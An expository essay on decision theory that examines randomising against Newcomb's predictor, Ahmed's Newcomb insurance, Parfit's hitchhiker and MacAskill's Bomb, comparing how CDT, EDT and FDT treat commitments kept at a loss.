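Conditioning on a policy can seem to let an agent improve the world by adopting strange plans. For example, the agent might plan to act out of character if it rains, hoping to make rain less likely. Everitt, Leike and Hutter block most such plans by requiring the agent to choose only policies it would still want to follow when the time came. The rain plan would usually fail this requirement, because once it rained, the strange act would not be the best one available.

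The same requirement stops policy conditioning from working as a commitment in the transparent-box problem. An agent who sees the million will still take both boxes under either version of EDT, because both versions start from what he has already observed. Meacham's cohesive decision theory differs because it evaluates strategies using the agent's initial beliefs.

### Tossing quantum coins

*Cheating Omega*, a LessWrong post, describes a player who uses chance to do better than a one-boxer. She commits herself in advance to tossing two quantum coins when Omega offers her the boxes. If both land tails, she will take both boxes, and otherwise she will take one. Omega can't foresee how the coins will land, but it can work out that she has a 75% chance of taking one box. If it fills the box for the likelier act, she will find the million every time and collect the extra $1,000 a quarter of the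 time. On average she gets:

¾ × $1,000,000 + ¼ × $1,001,000 = $1,000,250

Let p be the chooser's probability of taking one box. If p is above one half, she gets $1,000,000 plus (1 − p) × $1,000 on average. With p at 51%, her average is $1,000,490. As p approaches one half from above, the gain over certain one-boxing approaches $500.

The strategy also works against an Omega that sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose Omega works out the likelier act but predicts the opposite 1% of the time. Deciding by two coin tosses is then worth $990,250 on average, against $990,000 for certain one-boxing. The player needs a source of chance that Omega can't predict, though it doesn't have to be a quantum coin. A program that uses an ordinary random-number generator has no such source, because the generator follows a rule that Omega can also run.

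The player's commitment to following the coins matters more than the calculation suggests. Neal points out that someone who has decided to take one box with probability 0.8 can deduce that a predictor who knows this will predict one-boxing, so her actual choice is no evidence about what is in the box. If the coins then select one box, even an evidential decision theorist will see that taking both would get her $1,000 more. A player who would ignore the coins at that point is really a two-boxer, and a good predictor will leave her box empty. To profit from the coins, she has to follow them even when that means giving up the extra $1,000 while knowing that the other box is full.

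If many players took one box with probability 51%, Omega would be right about them only 51% of the time, and later players would have less reason to trust it. *Cheating Omega* suggests that Omega might predict two-boxing for such players to discourage them, although this would make its record even worse.

### Predictors that remove the gain

Under Nozick's rule, the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone it expects to choose at random, which defeats this strategy. A player who tosses coins then gets nothing if she takes one box and $1,000 if she takes both, so she should stop tossing them.

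Neal finds this rule unmotivated. He compares it to a rule that the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who uses logarithms while deliberating. People often randomise in games, and a theory of rational choice ought to be able to say whether they should. But a predictor doesn't need a special rule against randomising to remove the gain. In Aaronson's version, if it expects you to take one box with probability p, it fills the box with the same probability. Your average payoff is then:

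p² × $1,000,000 + p(1 − p) × $1,001,000 + (1 − p)² × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000

| Predictor's rule | Average payoff if you randomise | Payoff at p = 51% |
|---|---|---|
| Fill the box for the likelier act | $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, for p above one half | $1,000,490 |
| Leave it empty for randomisers | (1 − p) × $1,000 | $490 |
| Fill it with probability p | p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 | $510,490 |

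Under the third rule, lowering p by one percentage point costs you $9,990 on average, so your best policy is to take one box for certain, as in the original problem. Neal notes that the two theories still conflict, since EDT recommends p = 1 and CDT recommends p = 0.

Some readers of *Cheating Omega* suggested other ways to remove the gain from randomising. Omega might fill the box only for players whose probability of taking one box is above 99.95%, which limits that gain to 50 cents. Or it might remove a share of the million equal to the probability that the player takes both boxes, which gives the same average payoff as Aaronson's rule. The reply was that these suggestions change the game, because Omega is supposed either to fill the box or to leave it empty according to what it expects.

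Aaronson's rule has a natural justification, though. A reader argued that because quantum events are random, even an exact copy of a person would make different choices. Aaronson answered that the predictor only has to calculate the probabilities of those choices, which it could do if it knew the quantum state of the person's brain. He conceded that learning this state might be impossible.

A predictor that runs a single copy of the player doesn't need to calculate the player's probability of taking one box. If the copy flips its own coins and takes one box with probability p, a predictor that fills the real box exactly when the copy takes one box will fill it with probability p. The predictor won't be right every time, but a player who wants the million still does best by making p as high as possible.

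### Several unreliable copies

A predictor that runs several copies and goes by the majority comes closer to filling the box for the likelier act. Neal considers a predictor that can't measure the chooser's brain perfectly. It includes some randomness in each simulation to represent what it doesn't know, runs three simulations and follows the majority. If the real chooser and all three copies independently take one box with probability p, the predictor fills the box with probability:

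q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

The real chooser's average payoff is q × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000. It is highest when p is about 0.99983, where it exceeds $1,000,000 by eight cents. The gain is so small because two copies might both take both boxes, which would cost the real chooser the million. With five copies, the best p is about 0.994 and the gain is $3.87. As the number of copies grows, the maximum gain approaches the $500 in *Cheating Omega*.

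Neal then asks whether randomising would make sense to a chooser who doesn't know whether she is real. With three copies and one real chooser, he gives her a 1/4 chance of being real. As with the copies of Dorothea, each copy's choice matters only when the other two disagree, with probability 2p(1 − p), so taking one box is better by:

¾ × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 − ¼ × $1,000

If she expects all the others to take one box for certain, the first term is zero, since the predictor will fill the box even if one copy takes both. She should then take both, which is better by $250. But if everyone reasons this way, the box will be empty. The two terms cancel when p is 0.99983, which is also the best p for the real chooser. If p were slightly higher she would want to lower it, and if it were slightly lower she would want to raise it, so this policy is stable. Neal finds that CDT and EDT agree here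 because her beliefs about the others depend on the probability she adopts, not on how her own randomising turns out. Taking both boxes for certain is also stable under CDT, which is the problem Dorothea faced.

Neal thinks the benefit of randomising refutes the idea that the chooser and her copies are one person who must make the same choice each time. It does refute that idea if the copies have independent dice. But someone who holds that one decision governs them all can say that the decision fixes the probability p, and that each then rolls her own dice. On that view, 0.99983 is still the best value of p to choose.

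### Newcomb insurance

In the cases so far, people randomise on purpose. Neal argues that in a problem called Newcomb insurance, trying to follow CDT can make a person's choice effectively random even without dice. Arif Ahmed devised the problem to answer the objection that one-boxers could always have done better by taking both boxes.

The opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expects you to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The other box is always empty. After choosing, but before opening anything, you must bet on whether the predictor was right about you. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. Suppose the predictor is 80% accurate. Your total payoff is:

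| Strategy | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take one, bet it was right | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one, bet it was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Take both, bet it was right | $25 | $25 |
| Take both, bet it was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

If you use CDT to choose a whole strategy in advance, you will reject both strategies that bet on the predictor being right. Whichever boxes you take, betting that it was right always pays $50 less than making the other choice of boxes and betting that it was wrong. But once you have chosen your boxes, you should think there is an 80% chance that the predictor was right. Betting that it was right then has an expected gain of $5, and betting that it was wrong has an expected loss of $5, so CDT now recommends a bet that it ruled out when you were choosing a strategy.

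This is compatible with Everitt, Leike and Hutter's proof that, under CDT, choosing a plan is equivalent to choosing one act at a time. Their agents treat each act as evidence once they have performed it, and they allow for this when they evaluate later acts. The proof therefore doesn't cover someone who ranks the four strategies before doing anything, because she makes no such allowance.

Even choosing between the two remaining strategies is difficult. Taking one box and betting that the predictor was wrong pays $75 for certain. If p is now your probability that the predictor expected one-boxing, taking both boxes and betting that it was wrong is worth:

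p × $175 − (1 − p) × $25 = p × $200 − $25

If you are about to take one box, p is 0.8 and taking both looks better, at $135. If you are about to take both, p falls to 0.2 and taking both is worth only $15, so taking one looks better. In the original problem, your beliefs about the box also change with the choice you lean towards, but CDT's advice stays the same.

Neal imagines a button that switches your provisional choice between one box and two. A bell warns you that less than ten minutes remain, but you don't know when the choice will become final. A causal decision theorist presses the button whenever the other choice looks better, and soon presses it again. She spends about half the time on each choice, so her final choice depends on exactly when she last pressed the button. That timing might depend on an uncomfortable chair or a passing thought about dinner.

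A predictor that relies on facts such as her education can't foresee this. It would be right about her only half the time, but she is supposed to believe it has an 80% chance of being right. Neal concludes that Newcomb insurance, unlike the ordinary Newcomb problem, requires a predictor that simulates people's thoughts in detail. Putting money in the second box helps only if it is more than $50. CDT then stably recommends taking both boxes and betting that the predictor was right, but the problem loses the feature that made it interesting.

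Ahmed considers a more sophisticated chooser, who foresees that she will bet on the predictor being right and compares only the two strategies that include this bet. If she starts out thinking the predictor probably expected one box, she will take one, and her confidence will grow as she settles on it. If she starts out thinking the opposite, she will take both. Either choice is stable, but another strategy would have earned her $50 more whatever the prediction was. Ahmed uses this to argue that "you could have done better" is no better an objection to EDT than to CDT.

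Neal doubts that this chooser's decision would be stable, since she might notice that it depends entirely on a first impression and reconsider. Even if hers is stable, he expects many other people to use an unstable method, and the predictor would have to be accurate about them too.

If the predictor simulates people's thoughts, the chooser may be the simulated copy. A strategy is ratifiable if it still looks best after the chooser has decided on it and updated her beliefs accordingly. Neal averages the payoffs for the real chooser and the copy and finds that the only ratifiable strategy is to take one box and bet that the predictor was right. With a nearly perfect simulation, this strategy is worth almost $125, and no other strategy has a higher expected payoff. EDT also recommends it, and the chooser has no reason to change her mind when it is time to bet.

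## Parfit's hitchhiker and the Bomb: keeping a commitment at a loss

A chooser who might be the copy can easily keep to her strategy in Newcomb insurance. A commitment is harder to keep when keeping it can only leave her worse off, because the danger it guarded against has either passed or already arrived.

### Paying the driver

The best-known case comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man's car breaks down at midnight in a desert, and he stops the only other driver. He offers her a large reward for taking him home, but he can't pay until they get there, and he can't lie convincingly.

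*Functional Decision Theory* assigns numbers to the story. A hitchhiker is dying in the desert. Death would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. A driver will take her to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine there and hand it over. The driver can't make her pay once they arrive, but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. If the hitchhiker reaches the city, should she pay?

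Under CDT she should refuse, since paying can't affect a rescue that has already happened. She should also refuse under EDT, because she already knows she is safe and paying would only be evidence that she has $1,000 less. A follower of FDT asks what would have happened if her decision procedure had led her to refuse once in the city. The driver would probably have detected this and left her to die, so she pays.

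A hitchhiker who follows CDT or EDT, and who knows how she will reason in the city, can't honestly promise to pay. Judged in the desert, the two policies have these expected losses:

| Policy | Driver judges her correctly (99%) | Driver misjudges her (1%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay in the city | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse in the city | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |

Being someone who pays is therefore worth $979,010 before the driver decides. *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, an entry in an online reference work, suggests that the problem arises even if the driver is only fairly good at reading faces. With these figures, paying is the better policy if the driver's accuracy is above about 50.03%.

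However, the driver only detects lies, so a hitchhiker who sincerely expected to pay could pass the test, reach the city and then change her mind. Yudkowsky and Soares rule this out by assuming that she is clever enough to know in the desert whether she will pay in the city. A hitchhiker with less self-knowledge might do best of all, at least once, because she could get the ride without paying.

The driver predicts by reading the hitchhiker's face and doesn't run a copy of her, so a causal decision theorist at the cash machine can't argue that she may be a simulation whose payment will get the real hitchhiker rescued. If she has a reason to pay, it has to come from the commitment itself or from something she cares about besides money.

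### Why people pay the driver but take both boxes

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that paying the driver is equivalent to leaving the $1,000 behind when you can see a million in the other box. In both cases, you get the larger benefit only if the other party expects you to give up $1,000 afterwards. The payoffs also match if you subtract $1,000 from every outcome in the transparent-box problem. Taking the $1,000 when the big box is empty is then worth nothing, like dying in the desert, and leaving it when the big box is full is worth $999,000, like being rescued and paying.

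Yet many people would pay the driver but take both boxes in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that people answer differently because of how the two stories are told. In Newcomb's problem you see the money in front of you, while in the hitchhiker story you picture dying of thirst. A hitchhiker who refuses to pay also betrays someone who saved her life.

In *Can you control the past?*, Joe Carlsmith (2021) is happy to pay, but he worries that gratitude and the habit of keeping promises complicate the case. He suggests replacing the driver with a mean, unconscious AI system that demands you burn the money in the street and destroys itself before you reach the cash machine. Anyone who would still burn the money is keeping a commitment for its own sake.

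Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, thinks moral feelings offer a better solution than a new decision theory. To make an agent successful in a world like ours, he would design it to follow CDT and care what happens to others. A hitchhiker who would rather lose $1,000 than cheat her rescuer can follow CDT, promise honestly and survive, although she would still burn nothing for Carlsmith's machine.

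People who take one box only when it is opaque also have to keep a commitment at a loss. In another of Carlsmith's examples, your great-grandfather was a fairly good predictor who left the two boxes in the attic for your eighteenth birthday. You carry the opaque box downstairs and open it. Whatever you find, the $1,000 is still in the attic, and you could go back for it. Once an evidential decision theorist has opened the box, he no longer has a reason to leave the $1,000 behind. But if your great-grandfather foresaw that you would go back, and counted that as taking both boxes, he probably left the opaque box empty.

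### A bomb in plain view

The hitchhiker loses $1,000 by keeping her commitment. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2019) devised a case in which the loss is much greater. You must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs $100. Left contains a live bomb, and if you take it you will burn slowly to death.

A long-dead predictor simulated you to find out what you would do. It put the bomb in the Left box if it expected you to take Right, and kept that box empty if it expected you to take Left. It errs once in a trillion trillion cases. It left a note saying that it expected you to take Right. You are the last person in the universe, you have a happy life, and nobody will ever predict your actions again.

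CDT and EDT both recommend paying $100 for Right. MacAskill argues that FDT recommends Left, because if your decision procedure led you to take Left, it would also have led the simulation to do the same, and there would be no bomb.

The recommendation looks sensible in advance. Suppose that the predictor forecasts what you would do on seeing a bomb in Left, and that you would take Left if you found it empty. Let ε be the predictor's error rate, 10⁻²⁴, and let D be the sum of money whose loss would be as bad for you as burning to death. The two policies have these expected costs:

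Take Left even if there is a bomb: ε × D

Take Right if there is a bomb: (1 − ε) × $100

If D is $1,000,000, as in the desert, the Left policy costs 10⁻¹⁸ dollars on average and the Right policy costs almost exactly $100. Left is cheaper unless D exceeds about $10²⁶. You would commit to Right if you thought such a death was worse than losing any finite sum, but people accept far larger risks of dying painfully when they drive across town to save a few dollars.

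The Bomb reverses the hitchhiker's stakes. The hitchhiker pays $1,000 to keep a commitment worth $979,010, while in the Bomb you may die keeping a commitment worth less than $100. The two cases have the same structure, and in both the commitment has the better expected value in advance. But in the Bomb, someone who could not bring herself to take Left would have given up very little by failing to commit.

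### Is it irrational to take Left?

MacAskill thinks any plausible decision theory should satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If you know for certain what each option will get you, you should choose the one that gets you the most. You don't need a theory of expected value to decide between losing $100 and burning to death. MacAskill says a similar principle for near-certainty would do just as well, in reply to critics who might object that nobody should ever be completely certain about such things.

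Schwarz had already made the same kind of objection to FDT, calling its recommendations "insane" in several cases, including the transparent-box problem. In one of his examples, you can escape ruin by making a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer. The blackmailer predicts people's responses extremely reliably, and you will never face such a situation again. FDT recommends refusing, because people who would refuse seldom receive threats. Schwarz replies that you have received a threat, and that not being blackmailed isn't among your options. He concedes that neither side can prove its judgment from premises the other accepts.

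In a comment on MacAskill's critique, the decision theorist Abram Demski defends taking Left. He argues that the predictor's stated error rate implies that you could have been in other situations, and he thinks we may judge a policy by how it does across all of them. MacAskill had objected that this standard would have you choose an avocado sandwich because you once expected to prefer it, even after finding that you prefer hummus, when you should obviously choose hummus. Demski answers that the best policy in advance was to choose whichever you turned out to prefer, so his standard also recommends hummus.

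The sandwich reply works because the policy can adapt to what you learn without changing what you are likely to learn. In the Bomb, however, a policy of taking Right on seeing a bomb makes it likely that you will see one. Under Demski's standard, you should accept a tiny risk of dying to avoid an almost certain $100 charge, much as a gambler accepts a small risk of losing. But after seeing the bomb you can still leave the room alive for $100, whereas a gambler who has lost can't get his stake back by changing his mind.

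Soares denies that his theory ever gives up a sure gain. If the driver reasoned correctly, he argues, the hitchhiker can't both reach the city and keep the $1,000, so her real alternative to paying is death in the desert. Carlsmith wondered whether the hitchhiker could reply that she can see the cash machine, so if she refuses to pay, the driver must have been wrong. Soares thinks this treats the driver's accuracy as something she controls. By the same reasoning, taking Left while it contains a bomb is nearly impossible, because the predictor would have to have made its one mistake in a trillion trillion, though anyone who does take it will still burn.

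Yudkowsky and Soares rely most on the claim that followers of FDT end up better off. They ask whether you would want a daughter you love to follow a theory that made her worse off, and imagine parents hiding decision theory textbooks from their children. MacAskill replies that the best theory for her depends on the world she lives in. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would want her to follow any other theory.

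Schwarz gives an example without such persecution. A man is sure that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather exist and be miserable than not exist. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, the man would probably never have been born. Schwarz concludes that FDT tells him to have children, and that people who follow it here have much worse lives than people who follow CDT.

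### If the copy sees the bomb

MacAskill's predictor simulates you, so perhaps a causal decision theorist could base her choice on how likely she is to be the simulation. But another commenter on his critique pointed out that the story doesn't specify what the simulation sees.

If the copy finds Left empty, it will take Left, as anyone would. The predictor will then almost certainly leave the real Left box empty too. Someone who sees a bomb must be real and knows the predictor has made a mistake. She should take Right, and the commenter thought even updateless decision theory would recommend this.

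Suppose instead that the copy sees a bomb and reads the same note. The predictor runs one copy, ends the simulation when the copy chooses, and acts on that choice, except once in a trillion trillion times, when it does the opposite. Suppose also that the copy cares about the real chooser's money and life as if they were its own. As with transparent boxes, the chance of being the copy then depends on the chooser's policy.

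If she is a settled Left-taker, her copy takes Left, and the real chooser almost always finds an empty box. On seeing a bomb, she should put the chance that she is the copy at 1/(1 + ε), which approaches 1 as the predictor approaches perfection. If she is the copy and switches to Right, the predictor will put a real bomb in Left, and the real chooser, who is also a settled Left-taker, will set it off. So she should take Left to save the real chooser's life.

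If she is a settled Right-taker, her copy takes Right, and the real chooser almost always sees a bomb as well. She should then think it equally likely that she is the copy or the real chooser. Switching to Left would save the real chooser $100 if she is the copy, but would kill her if she is real. With D at $1,000,000, the advantage of switching is:

½ × $100 − ½ × ($1,000,000 − $100) = −$499,900

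| | Settled Left-taker | Settled Right-taker |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that she is the copy | Almost 1 | About ½ |
| What Left achieves if she is the copy | Saves the real chooser's life | Saves the real chooser $100 |
| What Left does if she is real | Kills her | Kills her |
| Better choice | Left | Right |

CDT therefore permits either policy to someone who has already settled on it. Dorothea had the same trouble with her copies, but here an undecided chooser is no better off. Suppose that on seeing a bomb she would take Left with probability x, and that she and the copy choose independently. If we ignore the predictor's errors, taking Left is better than taking Right by:

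[(2x − 1) × D + 2(1 − x) × $100] / (2 − x)

With D at $1,000,000, this is zero when x is about 0.49995. She should take Left if she leans towards it at all, and Right if she leans towards Right by more than a tiny amount. The possibility of being a copy only reinforces her initial inclination. She could break the tie by asking which policy was better in advance, but MacAskill and the defenders of FDT disagree about whether that should matter once she is facing the boxes.

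A copy that cares only about itself has no reason to save the real chooser, so the commenter thought a selfish person should take Right. But someone committed to taking Left is almost certain that she is the copy, so she only has to value the real chooser's life at more than about a trillionth of a trillionth of her own to stay with Left.

### The great commitment

In July 2026 Elias Schmied, who writes online about decision theory, suggested a way to keep FDT's recommendations without claiming that it is rational to burn to death. Everyone agrees that you should commit in advance to refusing a blackmailer who predicts your response, if you can. So you might commit now to do, in every such situation, whatever it would have been good to commit to beforehand. Schmied calls this the great commitment, and thinks it is good almost by definition.

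Someone who has made the commitment will pay the driver, refuse the blackmailer and take Left because of it, even if she agrees with MacAskill that these acts are irrational. Schmied suggests that the defenders of FDT have been developing "commitment theory", the study of how to bind our future selves, rather than decision theory, the study of which choices are rational.

Schmied retells the Bomb from the chooser's point of view. In his version, the Right box contains a glitter bomb that will take hours to clean up. The chooser weeps, curses the predictor, reaches for Right and stops a few inches short, unable to betray a past self. After an hour of pacing, the chooser takes Left and dies. He hopes this makes taking Left at least conceivable for a real person.

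He personally prefers a different account to the one he proposes here, which he thinks fails in the end because nobody can avoid the metaphysical questions it tries to set aside, such as what our choices can affect. The commitment is also vague, and he leaves the question of what it covers to later research. He says it is an empirical question whether anyone could keep it when her life was at stake.

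A reader of Carlsmith's essay had described a similar idea, in which two people with unshakable faith in CDT commit to a rule for all problems like Newcomb's and end up with something like FDT. Another reader objected that their rule would ignore predictors who had examined them before they committed, as the successor program in *Son of CDT* does. Yudkowsky made the same objection to Schmied, who answers that hardly anyone has been predicted in such detail before making the commitment. That may be true of his readers, but the chooser in the Bomb has been simulated. If she committed only after the simulation, then according to CDT her commitment came too late to keep the bomb out of Left.

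Carlsmith also asks how far back you should go in choosing which past self to obey. As a child you may have held religious beliefs that you now reject, and you wouldn't want those to govern your choices today. The answer isn't obvious even for the hitchhiker. Perhaps her best commitment would have been never to get into the car, since that would have given her younger self a reason to stay out of the desert. It is similarly hard to say which beliefs count as "initial" under Meacham's rule.

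### Judging people and acts separately

MacAskill proposes a less demanding alternative, which he calls Global CDT. It applies the causal standard to acts, characters, rules and anything else we might assess, so the right act and the right character are each the one with the best expected consequences. The hitchhiker does best to be a person who pays, but if she reaches the city, the right act is to keep her money.

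MacAskill compares this to chess. A player wins by checkmate, but one who thought only about checkmate would play badly. She does better to follow advice such as not bringing her queen out too early. Similarly, people who keep promises without calculating may get better results than people who calculate every time. MacAskill accepts that a good character can lead someone to act irrationally, and sees no contradiction because the character and the act are different things.

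Causal decision theorists already say that a disposition to one-box helps you only if you acquire it before the prediction. Likewise, in the Bomb, becoming a Left-taker does you some good before the predictor simulates you, but none once the bomb is in the box.

Schmied objects that Global CDT can't help people who never anticipated their situation. In Carlsmith's version of counterfactual mugging, a digit of pi replaces the coin, and Omega asks you for $1,000 because the digit is odd. Once you know the digit is odd, you know there was never a real chance that it was even, so acquiring a disposition to pay gets you nothing. The great commitment would still require you to pay. MacAskill could accept this as the right result.

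### When a commitment leaves no choice

Jan Betley, a reader of Carlsmith's essay, questioned whether paying the driver violates Guaranteed Payoffs. The principle applies to decisions, and Betley argued that if the hitchhiker has successfully committed herself in the desert, she no longer has a decision to make in the city. She walks to the cash machine and pays because that is the only thing she can do.

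Carlsmith found this view useful, but pointed out that we don't usually think of commitments as removing a choice, since someone who keeps a promise still chooses to keep it. He agreed that if a commitment does remove the choice, it avoids the violation, at least for people who have already made the commitment. Schwarz also understands binding as removing the choice.

On this reading, a chooser who has bound herself to take Left does nothing irrational when she takes it, because she doesn't choose it. Binding herself may well have been rational given the odds at the time, and she has had terrible luck. But this defense covers only physical commitments, so it doesn't apply to a chooser who is free to take Right and is wondering what she would have bound herself to do.

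Carlsmith suspects much of the remaining dispute is about words. Everyone agrees that it is better to be the sort of person who pays, and that you should commit yourself to paying if you can. People disagree about whether to call the payment rational or an irrational act that comes from a disposition worth having. He still thinks such cases can produce real conflict. Suppose you have a button that will destroy the world, and aliens will invade only if they predict that you won't press it. You hoped the threat would deter them, but they have begun to invade. You now have to decide whether to carry it out, even though being their slave is better than dying.

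### Does a resolution bind?

Carlsmith says that if he had a binding device in the desert, such as a bomb that would blow off his arm unless he paid, he would want to use it. He then asks why his survival should depend on having explosives, when he could learn to make commitments and keep them.

Schmied thinks people can do this, because thinking changes the brain and so changes what a person will do later. On this view, a resolution is a mild form of self-modification. For example, someone who tells herself at night that she will get up early may get up for that reason, even though she doesn't feel like it in the morning.

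But a resolution that holds for small losses may not hold for large ones. One of Schmied's readers was willing to give up a few hundred dollars to honour a past self's commitment, but not to burn to death. A good predictor would expect him to pay the driver and take Right, so he would survive the desert and pay $100 to avoid the bomb. Strengthening the resolution would save him at most that $100.

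A person who can keep a resolution may still doubt that she has a reason to. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to commit yourself to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as if you had committed yourself. Gauthier's view and resolute choice likewise hold that a plan or disposition can justify the act that carries it out.

In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) argued against Gauthier with a case about two people on a desert island who can't deceive each other. One has become someone who carries out threats, and hopes to enslave the other by repeatedly threatening to set off a bomb. It might then be better for the other to become someone who ignores threats. Parfit denied that this would make it rational to ignore one. If she is threatened anyway, by someone who will certainly carry out the threat, she will die if she ignores it, and her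 disposition to ignore threats has already failed to protect her.

By the time a hitchhiker reaches the city, her disposition to pay has saved her life. That may be why paying feels more reasonable than taking Left, although neither act achieves anything further. She may also care about keeping her word, and if that matters to her more than $1,000, even a causal decision theorist will tell her to pay. The same consideration would justify taking Left only for someone who cared more about keeping a commitment to her past self than about staying alive.
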